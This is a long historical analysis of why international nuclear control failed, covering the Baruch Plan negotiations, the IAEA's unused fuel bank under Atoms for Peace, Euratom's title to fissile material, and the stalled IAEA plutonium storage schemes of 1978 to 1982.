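Papers from Stalin's files show him agreeing to inspection, which complicates this explanation. The historian David Holloway analyses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported in *Cable No. 198* (1946) that the American press was making the same criticism of the Soviet proposals. He suggested adding permanent international control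 to them, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council.

Stalin, who was in Sochi, agreed two days later. The only change he wanted on this point was to separate atomic inspection from the inspection of general arms cuts. He wrote in *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (1946) that atomic inspection "may and should be permanent", but that inspection of other arms should stop once the cuts were complete, because after that it was "not favourable for us". He approved the final wording later that month. On 14 December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on arms reduction that contained most of the language Molotov had asked for.

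In the cable, Stalin considers which side would gain an advantage. Permanent atomic inspection would have affected the United States first, since it had all the known bombs and bomb plants, while permanent inspection of armies would have heavily burdened his own. Holloway doubts that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In his view, they wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to do so.

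The inspections that the Soviet Union described in June 1947 fit either view. Inspectors could have entered mines, plants and stores, checked stocks and studied production methods. The control agency could also have ordered a special investigation when it had reason to suspect a violation. Gromyko was wrong to claim that nobody objected to the substance of these measures, only to their failure to match the American plan. The majority complained that they virtually ignored secret plants, and the Americans dismissed them as mostly bookkeeping. Special investigations might have answered the complaint about secret plants, depending on how much evidence the agency needed to start one and whether a government could refuse. Those details would have shown whether the Soviet Union could accept the inspection that the United States needed.

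### Two bomb programmes

Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Most of the historians Zaidi and Dafoe cite think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control after that. He does not seem to have feared the bomb's effects or an arms race very much, and he expected either to catch up or to compensate with conventional forces. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he was sure Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

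This is probably the best single explanation, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. A government can start a weapons programme as insurance and still give it up later if offered enough in return. In 1946 the Soviet Union was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor, so it had little to give up. Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his bombs. Stalin never had to choose between his programme and an agreement that disarmed the United States, so nobody knows what he would have done.

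The American government was not trying very hard to make him choose. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 it had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to be blamed if the talks failed. Less than a month after his speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, which probably made its promise to give them up less convincing.

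American officials were confident of a long atomic monopoly, so they saw little risk in the plan's failure. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told Baruch's team that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. General Groves had thought that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, and in 1948 he still compared Soviet industry with America's as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He also believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the techniques to exploit poor ore quickly.

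It is hard to say how much this mattered. Bush and Conant had given the government a much better estimate, and advocates of international control had always assumed that the monopoly would end. If officials had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, they might have offered Moscow more, but they might also have built bombs faster or listened to the generals who wanted to attack first.

### Owners and voters

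Soviet delegates objected most consistently to the idea that set the American plan apart, an international agency that would own nuclear plants. Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In 1948 he said that the Soviet Union would not put any branch of its economy under foreign control, and that the agency would serve American industrialists and financiers.

Much of that was propaganda, but the voting records partly supported him. The Soviet side had lost 10 to 0 in the Commission and later lost 40 to 6 in the Assembly. An agency answerable to the same countries would have decided whether the Soviet Union could build a nuclear power station, and would have owned the fuel. Skobeltsyn, who wanted his government to be more flexible about inspection, still expected any such agency to be "in reality, probably… American".

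The veto mattered more here than Acheson and Wallace acknowledged. Although it could not stop a war between great powers, some kind of blocking vote might have protected the Soviet Union in the agency's routine decisions about licensing reactors, placing plants and sending inspectors. The Americans could not easily grant one, because a government that could block the agency's decisions could also block a search of its own territory. The majority instead offered treaty rules that would have limited what the agency could do with its property, but the same majority would still have interpreted those rules.

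The Soviet government took this fear seriously in private as well. In November 1948 it prepared secret instructions for its delegates on atomic production quotas. The instructions survive in Stalin's files, with "approved" written on them by hand. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (Digital Archive, 1948) allowed the delegates to discuss quotas only to find out what other governments thought. The government believed that quotas made no sense before a ban, since a country could turn its whole quota into bombs. It also believed that quotas would give the Americans and British a reason to demand a control agency, which would "certainly be turned into a tool" against the Soviet Union.

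Some people in Moscow seem to have hoped that quotas could replace international ownership, since an international agency might not need to own a country's plants if the country had a fixed limit. The directive rejects this idea on the grounds that a government could accept quotas and still face the demand for an agency with property rights.

Some Americans, as well as communists, disliked international ownership. An American mining executive told Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and be very difficult to manage, and John Hancock of Baruch's team thought that ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. They got much of what they wanted, because the Commission's first report said that the agency need not own mines or ore still in the ground. The Soviet Union got no such exemption for its plants. The majority could hardly have exempted them without giving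 up the plan's main idea, since plants that made fissile material were the most dangerous part of the industry.

### Was there a missed chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required a very different world. Examples are a world in which Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or one in which the United States and the Soviet Union had similar armies and numbers of bombs, which would have made an even trade easier to find.

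This seems right for the Baruch Plan itself. Even if Baruch had dropped his demand about the veto, the Soviet Union would still have had to reveal its mines first and let a hostile majority own its plants. Even if the Americans had also offered a fairer order of steps, the ownership problem would have remained.

Calling the failure "overdetermined" can make it sound more certain than it was, because its causes were not independent. Mistrust lay behind most of them. It made the order of steps matter so much, made inspectors look like spies, and made each government want its own bomb. A real improvement in relations could therefore have weakened several obstacles at once. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the obstacles were interrelated, that this was a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

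The best argument that a chance was missed rests on Soviet offers from the winter of 1946 and the following year. Within about eight months, the Soviet Union accepted permanent inspection in principle, joined a unanimous resolution on arms reduction, offered majority voting on some questions, described inspections that included special investigations, and agreed that plants and mines should open to inspection at the same time. An American government that wanted an agreement could have set ownership aside and asked how far these offers went.

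One historian, whose argument Wu reports, goes further and suggests that the United States might have won Soviet consent to foreign inspectors by recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu, writing in 1972, calls this a hypothesis that nobody could then prove or disprove. Files opened since then offer it little support. Holloway finds that the Soviet government cared about its public position but was building a bomb anyway, and in the 1948 directive it showed no interest in a bargain until the United States had accepted a ban.

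Even if the Soviet offers were sincere, they provided only for inspection, and governments would have kept their mines, plants and fissile material. Lilienthal's consultants had considered and rejected such an arrangement at the start of 1946. The United States would have had to give up its only bombs in exchange for inspections that might not have found a secret Soviet plant. It is hard to imagine the Senate agreeing to that. Still, the American negotiators should have asked what Moscow meant by "appropriate cases" and "special investigations", since asking would have taken very little effort.

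## Why did the IAEA not become a bank for nuclear material, and what did Euratom's ownership amount to?

By 1953 the 1946 Baruch Plan was unworkable, even if both sides had wanted it. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and inspectors could no longer expect to find all the fissile material that the Americans and Soviets had already made. Dwight Eisenhower, who became President that January, looked for a first step that did not require finding it all.

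The year before, the State Department had asked a panel led by Oppenheimer for advice on the arms race. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then spent about 25 years on its staff, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the panel feared the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy a hundred American industrial centres. It wanted the President to tell the public this, and both countries to keep their arsenals too small for a knockout blow. Eisenhower's speechwriter turned this advice into drafts that described little except catastrophe. In September 1953 Eisenhower seems to have thought of a more hopeful proposal, that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to a common pool for peaceful use.

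### Disarmament by deposit

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved" jointly contribute material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and protect the material, and scientists would find a way to make this "bank of fissionable material" nearly immune to surprise seizure. Experts would then use it for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity for countries short of power.

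Nobody could use the material in the bank to make bombs. The first deposits would be small, but they could grow as trust grew. Eisenhower thought the plan's great virtue was that it could start without a system of worldwide inspection. The agency would only have to weigh and test the material it received. Neither side would have to go first, since both could make deposits at the same time and either could stop if the other did.

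The drawback was that other countries could not tell from a deposit how much material the depositor had kept. If one country has enough material for 1,000 bombs, its rival has enough for 100, and each deposits 50 bombs' worth, the first gives up a twentieth of its stock and the second gives up half. Deposits in proportion to stocks would be fairer, but each country would then need to know how much the other had, which would again require inspection. Eisenhower left the ratios to private talks. Deposits also have to keep up with production, because a country that makes 60 bombs' worth a year and deposits 50 still adds 10 to its stock.

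The United States was arming much faster than that. By Fischer's figures, its arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, while the Soviet arsenal grew from 50 to 1,700. He calls the pool a "technical fix" that could not have made either government disarm before it had decided to. That seems right, since the governments could have used the pool to carry out a decision to disarm, but neither had made one in the 1950s.

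The Soviets at first dismissed the plan. Molotov, again foreign minister, pointed out to John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, that its reactors would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles was doubtful, and his adviser Gerard Smith had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how the Americans would prevent that spread, the best answer available was that "ways could be found".

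American officials also disagreed about what the plan was for. In May 1954 Dulles gave Molotov a note denying that the plan was a measure to control atomic weapons. Two years later Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the conference on the Statute that he hoped it would divert important amounts of material from bomb arsenals. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), an article by two American participants in the negotiations, quotes both statements and treats disarmament as one of the Agency's original aims.

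### A bank or a clearing house

A bank made little sense for the United States if the Soviet Union stayed out, because the United States would have been disarming alone. In November 1954 the American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a clearing house, matching countries that wanted material with countries that had some and never holding any itself. The United States began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada and four other uranium producers.

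In July 1955 the Soviet Union changed its mind, joined the talks and offered 50 kg of uranium-235. The Americans then moved partway back towards the idea of a bank. The final statute, which a conference of 82 states approved in October 1956, allows the Agency to act as a bank but does not require it to.

The IAEA's Statute deals with the supply of material in Article IX. The article gives the Agency duties that only a custodian would need:

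- It must protect what it holds against weather, theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure".
- It must spread its stocks so that no country or region has a large concentration.
- It must acquire stores, laboratories and physical defences as soon as practicable.

Under another article of the Statute, the Agency's staff includes guards. Bechhoefer and Stein thought Vienna, the future headquarters, was a poor place to store nuclear material. They suggested an island, where guards could dump it into the sea if somebody tried to seize it.

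The Agency could decide how much natural uranium to accept, because it might otherwise have received more than it could handle. The Statute gives it no such choice over fissile material. A South African delegate explained that a right to refuse fissile material would have been incompatible with the Agency's disarmament purposes.

Article IX of the IAEA Statute gives the Agency very little power to obtain nuclear material. Members offer whatever quantities they think advisable, and they expect payment. A member may store what it has offered until the Agency names a recipient, and the Agency can demand delivery to itself only of what is "really necessary" for its own operations and research. An offer lasts a year unless the Board decides otherwise. A government could therefore offer a large quantity, deliver none of it, and let the offer lapse. These rules work well enough for a clearing house,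 but they are a weak way to take material from the armed forces, because the material stays with the government that might want it back.

### Who could draw on the bank

Under Article XI, members were to get material from the bank through "Agency projects". A member that wanted fuel for a research reactor, for example, would send the Agency an explanation of its plans, and the Agency could send experts to look at the site. The Board of Governors would consider whether the project was useful and feasible, whether the country had the money and trained people to run it safely, and whether it could get the material elsewhere. The Board also had to share supplies fairly and consider the needs of poor countries. If it approved the project, the country would sign an agreement that set the price, ruled out any military purpose and provided for inspection.

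This was a fairly complete rule for releasing material, and it barred political conditions that the Statute did not provide for. Suppliers had no right to choose which project would receive their material.

The Board had 23 members and decided most questions by simple majority, with no veto. The negotiators considered giving contributors votes in proportion to what they gave, but found it too hard to compare the value of different materials. Instead, the outgoing Board chose 13 members based on their nuclear technology, uranium and region, and the General Conference of all member states elected the other 10. In practice, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada had permanent seats.

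If a country misused what it received, the Board could demand the material back and report the country to the Security Council. Bechhoefer and Stein observed that recovery would depend on the cooperation of the country that had broken the rules.

India's delegates found a different gap, which was that a country with a bomb programme could run its civilian reactors on the Agency's uranium and use its own uranium for weapons. The Agency would then have helped to make bombs, even though all the uranium it supplied was under inspection. India suggested that countries with military programmes should get nothing from the Agency, but the Statute contains no such rule. The countries it would have affected most were unlikely to ask for help anyway.

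### What governments pledged and what arrived

Three governments with nuclear weapons promised fissile material. The United States also undertook to match whatever other countries contributed before July 1960.

| Country | Uranium-235 pledged | Significant quantities, if all of it was LEU |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 kg, plus matching amounts | 67 |
| Soviet Union | 50 kg | 0.7 |
| Britain | 20 kg | 0.3 |

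With matching, the total would have been 5,140 kg, and the United States would have supplied nearly 99% of it. The Soviet pledge was less than the IAEA now considers enough for one bomb. Even the American pledge, as HEU, would have been only 200 significant quantities, or about one for every 90 American warheads in 1960. Most of it was apparently going to be LEU. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Sri Lanka offered natural uranium or similar source material.

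Almost none of this material reached the Agency. The United States sent gram quantities of fissile material to the Agency's laboratory. The Agency built no depot, hired no guards, and never drew up the price list that its Statute requires.

The Agency did arrange some supplies. In 1959 it obtained about three tonnes of Canadian natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Later it helped Pakistan get enriched uranium for a power reactor, and Mexico and Yugoslavia get power reactors with their fuel. But the goods went straight from the manufacturer to the customer. Fischer describes the Mexican and Yugoslav purchases as a legal fiction for governments that preferred not to be seen buying from a superpower. The Agency made almost no use of its power to hold a stock of its own until the LEU Bank. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* reports that the bank's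 uranium was the Agency's largest purchase since 1957.

### Why suppliers and customers went round it

The United States began competing with the Agency, through its own agreements with other countries, before the Agency existed. In 1954 Congress relaxed the law that had kept nuclear technology secret, and in May 1955 the United States signed its first agreement under the revised law, with Turkey. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union was also seeking customers, and Senator John Pastore warned that "we shall have lost the battle" if Moscow were the first to bring atomic power to Asia.

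The United States could win goodwill by giving uranium only if the recipient knew who had sent it. Many members of Congress also disliked the idea that a majority of the Board could send American uranium to the Soviet Union's allies. Bilateral agreements let the United States choose the recipient, set the terms and send its own inspectors. The Statute's fairness rules made the Agency acceptable to countries that wanted help but unattractive to the United States, which would have to provide nearly all of that help.

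The Agency's first Director General, Sterling Cole, was an American congressman who had chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The United States had insisted on him over Soviet objections, partly to keep Congress friendly. Cole attacked the bilateral agreements for taking away the Agency's business and demanded that his government change its policy, but it did not.

Customers had little reason to object, because dealing directly with the supplier was simpler and quicker and cost no more. There were also fewer customers than expected. Eisenhower had told the General Assembly that the capability for peaceful atomic power was "here today", but commercial reactors did not arrive until the 1960s. Uranium, which had been scarce in 1946, became easier to find, so customers could buy it elsewhere and had less need for a bank.

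The Agency also had no inspection system to reassure suppliers. Its Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for its safeguards division. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, remarked that the Cold War raged more violently there than in the UN itself. The United States used the lack of a working system as a reason to supply uranium bilaterally. This left the Agency with little to inspect, and so with little reason to build a system.

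In 1958 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium to Euratom, a new community of six western European countries, and accepted Euratom's own inspectors in place of the IAEA's. Cole and Strauss opposed this because the Europeans would in effect be inspecting themselves. Dulles's State Department favoured it for the sake of European unity. Eisenhower had proposed the bank, but he sided with Dulles, and the decision helped take away some of the bank's most promising customers.

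The bank was supposed to reduce arsenals and distribute civilian fuel. The pledges were too small and the arms race too fast for it to reduce arsenals, but it could have distributed fuel. The United States had the uranium and could have sent it through the IAEA, and countries that wanted American fuel would probably have accepted the arrangement. The fuel plan failed mainly because the largest supplier preferred to keep control.

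### Left with inspectors

Without material to store, the Agency was left with inspection, the method that the consultants of 1946 had studied first and rejected. Even inspection was limited at first, because a country does not accept safeguards just by joining the IAEA. Bechhoefer and Stein explain that it must sign a further agreement, normally as the recipient of a project, and that a country that only supplies material need not admit inspectors.

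Several developing countries likened the safeguards to colonialism, and the subject took up about half of the conference's debates. India's Homi Bhabha objected to a clause on depositing surplus plutonium, which he thought would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped. A compromise softened the clause, and the conference then approved the Statute unanimously.

The most important change let the Agency also apply safeguards to any of a country's nuclear activities at that country's request. Thailand proposed it, prompted by the United States. Some delegates thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would ask to be inspected. A committee working late at night did not bother to write a rule on who would pay for the inspectors.

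Governments made few such requests at first. During the 1960s the Agency's inspectors mostly took over checking bilateral deals at the request of the two governments. Then the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and the Thai amendment became part of the legal basis for applying them. Fischer notes that the result resembled the inspections the Soviet Union had offered in June 1947, except that the Soviet offer would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union.

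### A European owner

Euratom's founders made an international body the owner of fissile material, which the IAEA's founders had not attempted. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, a few months after the Suez crisis had shown how easily they could lose their oil. A committee of "three wise men" soon recommended that they build 15,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1967. Most of the enriched fuel would have to come from the United States.

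Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty makes special fissile materials the property of the Community. The term covers plutonium, uranium-233 and any uranium enriched in uranium-235, so it includes ordinary reactor fuel as well as material for bombs. Natural uranium is outside it. Article 87 then gives whoever has properly acquired the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's other rules. Between them, the treaty's articles divide up what a lawyer would normally call ownership:

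| Right or burden | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Legal title | The Community |
| Possession | The holder, such as a power company |
| Use and consumption | The holder |
| Gains and losses in value | The holder |
| First refusal on newly produced material | The Euratom Supply Agency |
| Signing supply contracts | The Euratom Supply Agency |
| Inspection | The European Commission |

Public ownership of fissile material was less unusual in 1957 than it sounds now. The American government owned all the fissile material in the United States until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The US Atomic Energy Commission leased its material to companies and could set the terms, whereas holders of Euratom's material need no lease because the treaty gives them the right to use it.

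If Arden, the imaginary country with 400 cans of plutonium, had joined Euratom, the Community would have owned the plutonium, but Arden's guards would have kept the keys to the vault. Arden could have taken out 100 kg for a civilian reactor. The Commission could have checked where the plutonium went, but could not have refused the withdrawal on the ground that the Community owned the material.

### The French bomb

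The Community's title covers only material under Euratom safeguards. Article 84 exempts material for defence once a government is specially processing it for that purpose or has placed it in a military establishment. Plutonium in a French warhead therefore belongs to France. Euratom's inspectors check that nobody diverts material from its holder's declared use, which the treaty does not require to be peaceful.

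The exemption for military material mattered a great deal to France. Its Prime Minister, Guy Mollet, had opposed a French bomb, but after the failure at Suez he decided to press ahead with one. When he signed up to Euratom a few months later, the treaty left him free to do so. The Soviet Union used the exemption against Euratom when the IAEA's Board discussed whether to invite a Euratom observer to its conference in 1958. The Soviet delegate contended that "no argument could cancel the military character of EURATOM". He lost the vote by 15 to 3, but he had a point, because Euratom's ownership did not cover material used for weapons and so could not do what the planners of 1946 had wanted ownership to do.

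Britain joined in 1973 with its own nuclear weapons, and the same exemption applied. In 2005, in a case about a British naval reactor, the Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, confirmed that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy.

### The right to sign

On paper, the Supply Agency is much more powerful than the IAEA's unused bank. Producers in the Community must offer it their ores, natural uranium and fissile material before they sell them, and it can buy or decline. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. These powers were meant to ensure equal access. In the 1950s the six member states expected uranium to be scarce, and a common buyer would stop a large country or company from cornering the supply.

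Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and the Euratom Supply Agency has never become the central merchant that the Euratom treaty describes. It settled for a simplified procedure in which the buyer and seller negotiate a contract and then send it to the Agency to conclude.

France resisted even this arrangement. The treaty required the Council, made up of the member governments, to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, but the Council did neither. The French government argued that the rules had lapsed, and its atomic energy commission made contracts without the Supply Agency. The European Commission took France to the Court of Justice, which decided in 1971 that the old rules stayed in force until the Council replaced them. France lost the case, but its reactors had kept running during the years it bypassed the Agency.

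Because the Agency has to sign supply contracts, it can also block them. In the 1990s a German power company, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, wanted to buy natural uranium. The Agency was trying to limit Europe's dependence on the former Soviet Union, and would conclude the contract only if the uranium came from outside it. The company sued and lost. The Agency's power in this case came from its exclusive right to conclude contracts rather than from ownership, since natural uranium is not Community property.

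### Did the title matter?

Defenders of Community ownership can cite the Court's Ruling 1/78, which treated ownership as one reason the Community should have a say in how others guarded its nuclear material. Governments were negotiating a convention on the physical protection of such material, and Belgium asked in 1978 whether member states could join it without the Community. The Court ruled that they could not, based on the Community's powers over supply and safeguards and on the treaty's placing of title in a common public authority. The states kept their own responsibilities, such as policing and criminal law, so both they and the Community had to take part.

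There is also a political argument for common title. In 1957, twelve years after the war, the prospect of a German nuclear industry worried Germany's neighbours. Under common title, plutonium from a German reactor would not belong to Germany alone, and Germany accepted this on the same terms as Italy or Belgium. Germany may have found it easier to accept inspectors from a body that owned the material than from a suspicious neighbour.

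Sceptics have the stronger case that Euratom's ownership gave it little control over nuclear material. German ministers and industrialists had disliked public ownership from the start and wanted a free market in nuclear fuel. Article 87 of the Euratom Treaty gave them most of what they wanted. The Community cannot use or profit from the material it owns, and does not normally hold it. Whoever holds the material bears the loss if its price falls. When the Commission has acted forcefully, it has relied on other parts of the treaty. In 1990 a fuel factory at Lingen in Germany exported enriched uranium by mistake, and the Commission put the factory under outside administration for four months. It used its power to penalise safeguards breaches, which would work just as well if the factory owned its uranium outright.

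Britain's departure from Euratom came close to a test of what the Community's ownership meant in practice. Until the end of 2020, the Community held title to Britain's civil fissile material. Britain had one of the world's largest stocks of separated plutonium, at Sellafield in north-west England. Under the withdrawal agreement, title to the Community's material in Britain passed to whoever had held the right to use it. Nobody had to move the material or change how it was secured. Britain did have to set up its own safeguards inspectorate and make new nuclear cooperation agreements with countries such as the United States and Canada, which took years.

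Some of the material in Britain belonged, in the everyday sense, to companies in the remaining member states. The negotiators gave up the title to that material, but the withdrawal agreement preserves the Commission's right to require that it be deposited in a store under the Commission's supervision, and a say in sales to buyers outside the Community.

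## Why did international plutonium storage stall?

One power in the IAEA's Statute could still have made the Agency a custodian. Article XII.A.5, the clause that Bhabha attacked in 1956, lets the Agency require countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Until the mid-1970s, the Agency had little occasion to use this power, because only a few countries reprocessed spent fuel and none of their plants was under safeguards.

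### Stockpiles within the rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Oil prices had just risen sharply, and Fischer recalls that influential Americans expected nuclear power to spread quickly worldwide and reprocessing plants to follow soon after. France planned to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply one to Brazil, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Other Fissile Material* (2018).

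India's reactor was outside IAEA safeguards, so its test did not show that safeguards had failed. The Agency's staff were more worried about countries that would follow the rules. The IAEA's 1977 article *International Plutonium Management* points out that safeguards require meticulous accounts but "do not inhibit the production or acquisition of separated plutonium". If Arden, the hypothetical country with 800 kg of plutonium, keeps accurate accounts, inspectors have no violation to report, however much plutonium it separates. It can then leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice and have weapon components within weeks.

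Governments had a civilian reason to separate plutonium. Uranium looked scarce, and they expected to need breeders, which are reactors that make more plutonium than they burn. Ordinary reactors could also use some plutonium in mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. But reprocessing was separating plutonium faster than breeders and MOX fuel were using it, and the Agency's staff expected the surplus to grow for the rest of the century.

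### What Article XII.A.5 allows

The article gives the Agency three powers over plutonium and other fissile material that a country recovers from spent fuel:

- It can approve the method of reprocessing, to make sure that it does not lend itself to diversion.
- It can require the country to use the material only for peaceful research or in reactors, "existing or under construction", that the country specifies.
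- It can require the country to deposit any excess over what those uses need, but must return it promptly on request for the same kinds of use.

These terms favour the depositing country. It names the reactors, so it largely determines how much of its plutonium is excess. Even plutonium for a half-built reactor counts as needed. The article sets no timetable and no test of whether a request for return comes too early.

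The article's opening condition, quoted in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983), also limits these powers to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards. Membership alone therefore gives the Agency no claim on a country's plutonium, civil or military.

In June 1976 the Director General set up a small group of staff to study how the Agency might use the article. Their tentative conclusions, which the IAEA published the next year, were fairly encouraging. They thought the time might be right to activate the deposit power, and that a plutonium store would not cost much by the Agency's standards, though the Agency was unlikely to pay for it alone. They said the rules should apply equally to every country and cover releases for domestic use as well as export. They thought the most practical course was for the interested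 countries to design the system together under the Agency's auspices.

The staff also noticed that many countries would have been "very eager" for somebody to take their spent fuel permanently, but wanted either compensation for the plutonium in it or the plutonium back.

### Four years of experts

Meanwhile, the American government tried to stop civil reprocessing altogether. President Carter feared that plutonium would become an ordinary article of trade. In October 1977 he launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study in which 66 countries eventually took part, hoping it would persuade them to dispose of spent fuel without reprocessing it. The participants were not persuaded and declined to call any fuel cycle more dangerous than another, but they recommended international cooperation in storing plutonium.

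In December 1978 the IAEA's Director General convened an expert group on plutonium storage, which worked until February 1980. Most countries with advanced nuclear programmes sent representatives. The group started from the premise that countries would place all separated plutonium in excess of their current needs under international control, and would get it back under rules still to be agreed. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, the fullest of the later accounts, reports that the experts ran into trouble over the meaning of "excess", the conditions for release and the location of the stores.

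Excess plutonium is hard to define without deciding how much a fuel industry needs on hand. The James Martin Center puts a normal working stock at one to three years of throughput. An industry that handles 8 tonnes a year, the amount Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, would therefore keep 8 to 24 tonnes. An allowance that seems reasonable would thus leave 1,000 to 3,000 significant quantities outside the store.

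Reprocessing plants were the obvious places to store plutonium, because transporting it exposes it to theft. But the Agency's staff expected most of the plutonium to come from Western Europe, and under the Statute, the Agency must not concentrate its stocks in one region.

The experts spent three years on a single scheme. In early 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, which became known as Alternative B, and the original became Alternative A. Three other countries responded with a scheme stricter than the original. According to the IAEA's *Annual Report for 1982* (1983), the experts finished in October and sent all three schemes to the Board of Governors without recommending any.

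*Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (De Montmollin, 1983) gives this sequence, but its summary identifies the sponsors only as "a group of developing countries" and "three other countries". Turrentine, who worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, is less neutral in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983), where he wrote that some participants "broke ranks".

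Berkhout describes the range of options but does not say who sponsored each one or what it was called. Matching his account to the three schemes therefore takes some inference, particularly for the original scheme, which lay between his two extremes.

| | Looser scheme (developing countries) | Original scheme | Stricter scheme (three other countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium covered | Whatever a country chooses to register as excess | All separated plutonium beyond current needs | All separated plutonium, all the time |
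| Proof of use | Probably none beyond the request | Probably a "statement of use" | A statement of use, which the Agency assesses |
| Who decides on release | The owner | In dispute | The Agency |
| Where the plutonium is | Probably in national stores | In international stores, at sites not agreed | Wherever the Agency can control it, including fuel plants |
| Are duties equal? | Nobody has a duty to deposit | Same duty for all civil plutonium | Same duty for all civil plutonium |

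Even the stricter scheme would have been equal only for civil plutonium. Countries with nuclear weapons would have kept their military stocks outside it.

### A breeder that is running late

Suppose Arden has deposited all 800 kg of its plutonium and is building a breeder that needs 500 kg for its first load of fuel. The reactor was due to start in two years, but the builders now say five. Arden still asks for the 500 kg now, about 62 significant quantities, because its fuel plant is ready and its staff have no other work.

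Under the looser scheme, Arden gets the plutonium immediately. The plant makes it into fuel in perhaps a year, and the fuel then sits in a national store for four years. Inspectors can count it easily, but Arden could still extract the plutonium by fairly simple chemistry, because unused fuel lacks the intense radioactivity of spent fuel. Other governments would know how much plutonium Arden took out and when, but nobody could stop it.

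Under the stricter scheme, Arden has to show why it needs the plutonium now. The Agency can see that the breeder is real and that 500 kg is the right amount, but also that Arden won't need the fuel for another three years. It could refuse the request, or release the plutonium in batches as construction progresses. After any release, the Agency would keep control of the plutonium at the fuel plant.

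During the delay, Arden's plant would stand idle and its plutonium would deteriorate. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years, so about a fifth of it would decay in five years. It decays into americium, which makes the material more dangerous to handle. Arden might also suspect that some governments on the Board were using the late breeder as an excuse to block a programme they disliked.

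Under the original scheme, it is unclear whether the Agency must release the plutonium to Arden now, because the experts never settled whether it may judge the timing of a request. Arden's request meets the terms of the Statute, because the breeder is under construction. If the Agency may check only that the reactor exists and that the quantity is plausible, it has to release the plutonium, but if it may also judge the timing, it can wait.

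The scheme would also have needed a rule for plutonium released to a reactor that then fell behind schedule. Plutonium that Arden needed in January might be excess by June, and Arden would then have to return it, perhaps after it had been made into fuel.

### Reasons for the failure

The experts could not agree on a text because they disagreed over the release of stored plutonium. Berkhout describes the main dispute as whether the IAEA could withhold plutonium when it doubted that the owner would use it peacefully. In 2005 another expert group reporting to the IAEA reviewed this and similar schemes from the 1970s and 1980s, and concluded that they had failed mainly because governments could not agree on the non-proliferation conditions for taking part.

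A right to refuse to release stored plutonium is useful to a country's neighbours only if the Agency would sometimes exercise it. But owners could not be sure that the Agency would refuse only countries that cheated, because its Board consists of governments, and the American government had recently opposed any civil use of plutonium.

But the release rule was not the only obstacle, or the Board could have adopted the looser scheme, which required almost nothing of owners. Even that scheme would have provided some warning, because a country that had registered its plutonium would have had to request it openly or seize it. Governments that wanted strict rules may have feared that such a weak scheme would make stockpiles look respectable.

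Unequal treatment of states had made many developing countries suspicious. Since 1977 the main nuclear exporters had restricted sales of reprocessing technology, even to countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many developing countries complained about this at the treaty's 1980 review conference. The United States wanted other countries to give up civil plutonium while the nuclear-weapon states went on separating plutonium for warheads. A strict storage scheme could easily have looked like another restriction on latecomers to nuclear technology.

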